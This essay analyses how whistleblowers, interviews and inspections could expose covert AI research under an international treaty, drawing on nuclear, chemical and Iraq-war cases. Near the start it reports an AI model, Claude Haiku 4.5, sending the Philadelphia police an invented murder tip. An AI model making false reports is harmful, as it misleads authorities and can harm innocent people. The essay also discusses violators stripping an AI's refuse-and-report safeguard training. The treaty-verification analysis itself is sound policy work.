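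Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove this training, but somebody would have to do it, and that person could reveal the violation. This is a weak safeguard, because one trusted engineer might be enough, and that person could start with a model that anyone can download.

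AI systems could also send false reports, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it gave the Philadelphia police an invented murder tip. If AI systems ran a million experiments a year and wrongly reported one in 10,000, inspectors would receive 100 false reports a year.

AI systems do have one advantage over human witnesses, because inspectors could read everything they write. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. Automation may therefore give inspectors better records but fewer witnesses at sites that developers have declared, while at a hidden site inspectors would have no records or witnesses at all.

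### Whether they would object

AI researchers have no norm against most of the work a treaty would restrict, but a treaty might create one. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them what the rules forbid. Researchers could also ask the treaty's technical body which work was allowed.

Scher expects the threat of prison, the stigma and the loss of investment to cut the total effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative. The top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so a cut of that size would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people, which is still enough for a covert project.

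Researchers who continued the banned work would also be less likely than most to report one another. Criminal penalties would first deter those who respect the law or fear the technology, who are also the most likely to speak out. The law could therefore make violations much rarer but make the remaining ones harder to discover through insiders.

A covert project is most exposed while it is recruiting. If one researcher in four would accept an illegal job, a manager who wanted 20 recruits would have to approach about 80, and the 60 who refused would know that something was going on. Scher proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters or as researchers looking for illegal work. Managers would then have to fear that any promising candidate was an investigator. A government could avoid much of this risk by choosing people it had already vetted for other secret work.

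Leaders can also change what their staff regard as disloyal. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, an order Scher cites as a precedent. The replies filled nearly 700 pages, so some employees who had kept quiet were willing to report when their superiors asked. But they reported to the agency itself, and the public learned of the abuses only when the New York Times exposed some of them in December 1974. A leader who had authorised restricted research would have no reason to give such an order sincerely.

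### What happened to Vanunu and Mirzayanov

Mordechai Vanunu's case shows that insiders sometimes expose secret weapons work and can be severely punished for it. He worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre for about nine years, until he lost his job in 1985. In 1986 he gave the Sunday Times in London 57 photographs he had taken inside the centre. An Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where others drugged and abducted him, and a court in Israel tried him in secret. According to The Online Citizen's *The man who told the truth the world already knew* (2026), he spent 11 of his 18 years in prison in solitary confinement and, four decades after his disclosure, still cannot leave Israel.

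Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at a secret Moscow institute that had developed Novichok, a family of nerve agents. His wife told the Los Angeles Times (*Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero*, 1992) that he first tried to warn the outside world in a Moscow tabloid in 1991. Nobody in the West reacted, but his superiors noticed. In February 1992, after 27 years at the institute, he was among the first to lose their jobs when it cut its staff. That September he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller account in the Moscow News, and on 22 October about 15 men came to his flat to arrest him.

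Prosecutors charged Mirzayanov with revealing state secrets, which carried up to eight years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets at the time, so the prime minister added them the following March and applied the change retroactively. The authorities jailed Mirzayanov again when he refused to take part in his closed trial. In March 1994 the chief prosecutor dropped all the charges, largely because of Western pressure, according to a David Wise article that Senator Moynihan placed in the Congressional Record (Moynihan, *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, 1994).

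Both men had worked for years before speaking, and both made their main disclosures after losing their jobs. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that inspectors should talk to people who have recently left. The draft by Scher and colleagues would help with this because it allows inspectors to track where researchers from restricted fields are working.

Mirzayanov's account was true, but it was unclear whether he had exposed a violation. A Russian official told the Los Angeles Times that the work would break no formal pledge, because states had not yet signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an earlier agreement with the United States banned production, and President Yeltsin had promised in January 1992 to observe it, although neither country had ratified it. The American ambassador therefore described the work as contrary to a treaty obligation. Waller (2016) writes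 in *Post Soviet Sakharovs* that Mirzayanov believed the work broke both current and coming commitments. An AI researcher could face the same kind of dispute whenever the technical body changed its list of prohibited methods.

Mirzayanov's disclosure also took a long time to affect the treaty. He argued that the convention's lists of chemicals omitted Novichok agents because Russia had kept them secret, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*. The convention bans any poison made as a weapon, but the lists determine which chemicals states must declare to inspectors. Member states did not agree to add Novichok agents until November 2019, 27 years after his article and a year and a half after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

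The draft by Scher and colleagues would have given both men stronger legal protection. It cancels any contract that forbids disclosing a violation, offers asylum to informants and their families, and makes retaliation itself a violation. Mirzayanov might have benefited, since foreign governments could have cited a binding rule instead of a general principle. Vanunu was already abroad when Israel seized him, so he would have needed guards as well as asylum.

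Money might also persuade some people to come forward. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case against Merrill Lynch in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement.

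The commission can afford such sums because the offender pays them. A treaty body would need another source of money if the offender were a government that refused to pay. Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of their text because governments might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country.

### Telling a true alarm from a false one

The best-known informant about Iraq's weapons, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story. Al-Janabi, codenamed Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 as an asylum seeker and told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States included his claims in its case to the UN Security Council in February 2003. That month, UN inspectors visited the site he had described and found nothing to support him, but the American-led invasion went ahead in March.

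Curveball was seeking asylum, which treaty designers now propose as an incentive for informants. Asylum is still reasonable to offer, because honest informants need it more than liars do, but inspectors cannot treat a request for protection as a sign of sincerity. The inspectors were right to check his claim by visiting the site, while the governments that went to war treated the claim itself as strong enough evidence to act on.

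A true story can also look false at first. A week before the Sunday Times published Vanunu's account, the Sunday Mirror presented him as a possible confidence trickster. The Sunday Times reached a different conclusion because it had shown his photographs to nuclear scientists and had one of them question him at length. An AI researcher might have only a file of code or an internal memo, and an AI system can now forge either convincingly. Inspectors would need details they could check without trusting the informant, such as the address of a building or the serial numbers of its chips.

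Rotblat saw that a government planning a violation might discredit the system by flooding it with hoaxes. Suppose inspectors receive 1,000 reports in a year, of which five are true, and their screening passes 80 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones, leaving four true reports and about 50 false ones. If they can carry out 20 inspections and choose at random, they can expect to investigate one or two of the true reports. If the violator sends 1,000 hoaxes that are as convincing as the other false reports, about 50 more pass the screening, and the inspectors can expect to investigate fewer than one true report.

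Rotblat wanted inspectors to ignore anonymous reports, investigate people who reported under their own names, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. These rules would stop most hoaxes, but they would also exclude people who have the best information but are too frightened to give their names. Scher and colleagues would accept anonymous reports. A reasonable compromise is to follow up an anonymous report only if it contains something inspectors can check, so that its value depends on its details rather than its sender. Baker and colleagues would similarly pay rewards only when independent evidence confirmed the allegation.

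NTI imagined outside experts publicly calling a site suspicious while governments, using classified information, privately reached a different conclusion. It judged that states were not prepared for such a disagreement. A government that knew an accusation was false might be unable to prove it without exposing its own spies.

### Conditions for researchers in China

An AI treaty would need both the United States and China, and researchers in China warn publicly about advanced AI. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other senior Chinese scientists met Western colleagues in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. With Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, they signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Participants at a later meeting in the series, in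 Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed public commitments on safety drawn up by an industry association. In November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed internet conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society because within 10 to 20 years it might take over the rest of the work people do.

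These statements are good evidence that scientists in both countries share some fears. They are weaker evidence that Chinese researchers would report a violation, because the speakers were warning about a technology in general and had official approval, or at least tolerance. Also, most of the Chinese scientists at the international meetings worked at universities and research institutes rather than at the leading companies. There is no well-known Chinese counterpart to Jacob Coxon's resignation or the letters against Project Maven.

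Chinese scientists have reacted strongly when a colleague broke a professional norm. After He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, more than 120 Chinese scientists quickly signed a letter condemning the experiment as crazy. A court later sent him to prison. If a laboratory in China broke an AI treaty against the government's wishes, researchers might well react as loudly.

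Chinese workers can protest against their employers within limits. In 2019 programmers started an anonymous campaign against working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. They organised it on GitHub, an American website, and several Chinese browsers blocked the page. People who embarrass the authorities take a larger risk. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning former classmates about a new illness. He died of the illness, and an official inquiry later cleared him.

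China also encourages some whistleblowing. In 2019 its cabinet, the State Council, called for generous rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious breaches of regulations to the Chinese authorities. But giving state secrets to a foreign organisation can bring life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death, and in 2023 China widened its definition of espionage. A treaty body with foreign inspectors would need an explicit exception in Chinese law.

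Researchers may also find it hard to reach anyone abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States, and wanted those who went to report whom they had met. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Restrictions like these would close the route that Vladimir Pasechnik took out of the Soviet Union. Communicating from home is also risky. WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* warned more than a decade ago that a server owned or controlled by the Chinese government logged every visit to a website.

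Rotblat argued, against the general view, that citizens' reporting could work even under a dictatorship. A country such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq would either refuse to join the treaty, and so reveal its intentions, or join and have to accept monitoring offices where its citizens could report violations. Only a few genuine reports would be needed. The argument works best against a weak state that faces a united coalition. Under an AI treaty, China would be one of the coalition's two leaders and could negotiate the terms on which its citizens visited such offices.

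The contrast between the two countries is smaller when a government runs the project. An American who reveals classified work can also face a long prison sentence, and Edward Snowden, who exposed the PRISM surveillance programme in 2013, has lived in Russia ever since. The open letters and public resignations of recent years came from people at commercial companies, so an inspector should not expect them from a classified American laboratory either.

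### Two countries, one noisy and one silent

How much complaints reveal about compliance with the treaty depends on how often people in each country would complain even if their laboratories were obeying it. Suppose staff at AI laboratories in country A publish open letters and resign nearly every month, while those in country B never do. An inspector who expects complaints to come mainly from laboratories that violate the treaty will suspect A, perhaps wrongly.

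The table below uses invented figures. The inspector starts by assuming a 10 per cent chance that each country is violating the treaty. People in A complain about many things, so complaints are almost as common there when everyone is complying as when someone is not. In B, hardly anyone dares to complain.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a public complaint in a month if the country is complying | 90% | 0.1% |
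| Chance if it is cheating | 95% | 1% |
| Suspicion after a month with a complaint | 10.5% | 53% |
| Suspicion after a month without one | 5.3% | 9.9% |

After a month with one complaint in A and none in B, the inspector's suspicion of each country is still about 10 per cent. But a single complaint in B would be surprising and would raise suspicion of B to 53 per cent.

An inspector who applied the same figures to both countries would be badly misled. Suppose he assumes that complaints appear in 50 per cent of months in countries that violate the treaty and in 10 per cent of months in countries that comply. After one month with complaints in A and none in B, he would put the probability of cheating at 36 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B. After two such months, he would put it at 74 and 3 per cent. If B were running a covert project, he would be inspecting the wrong country and growing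 more confident each month.

This mistake would also give A's government a reason to press companies to silence their staff, because fewer open letters would mean fewer inspections. A would then come to resemble B, and inspectors would lose their best source of information about A. One remedy is to give every country a basic number of inspections, however often its researchers protest, and to add more only when someone makes a specific claim that inspectors can check. Inspectors should also compare each country with its own past.

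Some critics worry about the opposite mistake. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes how outside analysts, most of them based in the United States and Western Europe, tend to treat secrecy as suspicious and openness as evidence of innocence. They also look mainly at countries that the US government already distrusts. An inspector who treated secrecy this way would accuse B simply because it was quiet, which the table doesn't support either.

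### Private meetings, interviews and signed statements

A confidential channel would reduce the differences between countries, because people who are afraid to protest in public might still talk in private. Baker and colleagues assume that a determined government could watch its researchers on video and tamper with their computers, so ordinary encryption would not protect them. They propose that employers regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. All of them would go, and every visit would last equally long, so an employer could not identify an informant by who attended or how long they stayed.

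The inspectors could use these visits to check what a company had declared. An employee would read the declarations about her own work on a computer, while representatives of both sides stayed where they could not see the screen. She might notice that a list of experiments was incomplete even if she had never suspected a violation. This would partly solve the problem that people who each see only part of a project know too little to recognise wrongdoing. The check would fail if the employer sent only loyal staff, or if every member of the project was prepared to lie.

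The other proposals are less private. Scher and colleagues would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, but let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official protecting a researcher from foreign pressure can also hear what she says. Baker and colleagues offer a better safeguard, in which the two sides would agree in advance on what inspectors could ask, and employees could tell their employer afterwards if an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets.

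The UN inspections in Iraq show how hard private interviews are to arrange and to interpret. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the inspections, told the Security Council that his staff had asked to interview 11 people in Baghdad. All of them would talk only at Iraq's own monitoring office or with an Iraqi official present. Many observers took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the war. Iraqi scientists had reason to fear talking privately with foreigners whether or not Iraq had anything to hide.

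The draft by Scher and colleagues poses a more serious danger to informants. One clause requires the technical body to protect their identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary. Another requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese or American researcher reported a secret project in their own country, their government would therefore receive the report. Even if the body removed the researcher's name, the managers of a small project could probably guess who had written it. The draft needs an exception for reports about the state that would receive them.

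Signed statements require the least effort of the proposals. Scher suggests that organisations likely to do restricted research should regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, declaring that no such work is active or planned. He models this on the American law under which chief executives must certify their companies' accounts and false certification is a crime. He thinks that a highly competent violator would easily defeat the measure, and a covert project would submit no statements.

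Inspectors would learn more from a missing signature than from a signed statement. Suppose an employee at a complying company signs 99 per cent of the time and one at a violating company signs 90 per cent of the time. If an inspector initially put the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, a signature would lower it only to about 9 per cent, but a refusal would raise it to about 53 per cent. Inspectors would learn most if they, rather than the employer, chose who had to sign.

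Scher also suggests research into lie detection but concedes that scientists have not shown that current methods are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better methods because governments could abuse them. Their caution seems right for a treaty that would include authoritarian states, which could use the same methods to expose dissidents' opinions.

### How much to expect of whistleblowers

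Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective methods for finding covert projects. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either would be. The two judgements are compatible, because a method can be better than the alternatives and still miss most violations. Satellites, meters and code reviews are of little use for finding a small team in an unknown building, so insider tips may be the best method available even if they are rare.

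Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programmes would overcome a serious effort to divide up knowledge and secure loyalty, even in projects with hundreds of contributors. Restricted research could involve far fewer people, which would make it harder to detect this way. Wasil and colleagues reach a similar view, and name secrecy and small teams as the obvious ways to evade such programmes. They too recommend regular meetings in person, but these need the consent of the state under suspicion, and inspectors could not summon staff from a site the state has not disclosed.

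Other sceptics doubt that citizens should take part in verification. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* (Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim), Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan argues that people in India and many other developing countries might seem unpatriotic if they helped, and that it could be irresponsible to encourage them. Many people in these countries regard arms control as an instrument of Western domination. Ibrahim Said Ibrahim, an Egyptian contributor, wonders whether such schemes might lead some people to conceal information. An AI treaty that preserved the lead of a few rich countries could easily provoke the same resentment.

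Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, objects that states have co-opted today's societal verification efforts to serve American and Western interests. She wants citizens to hold their own governments to account, as the idea's founders intended. For AI, this would mean asking American researchers to report American violations as readily as Chinese ones, and giving inspectors from both countries the same access.

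In WMD Junction, Bryan Lee raises practical objections to inspection by the people: social media users are not anonymous, most states have failed to pass or enforce even basic whistleblowing laws for companies, and the information that citizens share is often wrong. He would use help from selected experts instead.

These criticisms count most against schemes in which ordinary people collect data on their phones. They matter less for a researcher who has seen a prohibited experiment and talks privately to an inspector, because she is already an expert and does not need to post anything online. But patriotism and fear affect her as much as anyone else, and legal protection can do only a limited amount to reduce either.

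### From a signal to an inspection

A letter, resignation or tip might justify an inspection but not an accusation, because mistakes about the two do different amounts of harm. Suppose that missing a violation would be four times as bad as a needless inspection. Inspecting is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a violation is above 20 per cent. If a false accusation would be nine times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty state straight away, inspectors should accuse only when the probability is above 90 per cent.

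By these standards, the complaint that raised suspicion of country B to 53 per cent would justify an inspection but not an accusation. A complaint in country A, where suspicion stayed close to 10 per cent, would justify neither. The inspectors would only have to decide whether an inspection was worthwhile, not whether the person who complained was right.

Inspectors could also start with smaller steps, such as comparing a tip with records of chip sales, electricity use and hiring, and then interviewing people who had recently left. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state can raise a concern with the state it suspects, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If doubts remain, "credible information" can lead to a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections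 a year.

These inspections are better suited to finding hidden chips than hidden research. During the 24 hours, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave, but a team could delete its files or transfer them over a network. Scher is more hopeful because research is difficult and scientists benefit from keeping notes, which leave evidence. Inspectors would be more likely to find that evidence if a state had to preserve its computer logs once another state raised a concern.

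An accused government could also stop the inspection. The draft requires every member of the treaty's executive council to agree to it, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block a visit to its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. Even so, according to Scher, no state has ever used its right to request one. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, which would at least give a veto a consequence.

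The most dangerous gap concerns the use of force. The draft lets a state take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including military strikes, on "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The council would review these actions but would not have to approve them first. The technical body must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing, so a false report like Curveball's could reach a government that is free to act before any inspector visits the site. Scher and colleagues could reduce this risk by stating that an informant's claim is not credible evidence for using force until an inspection or an independent record supports it.
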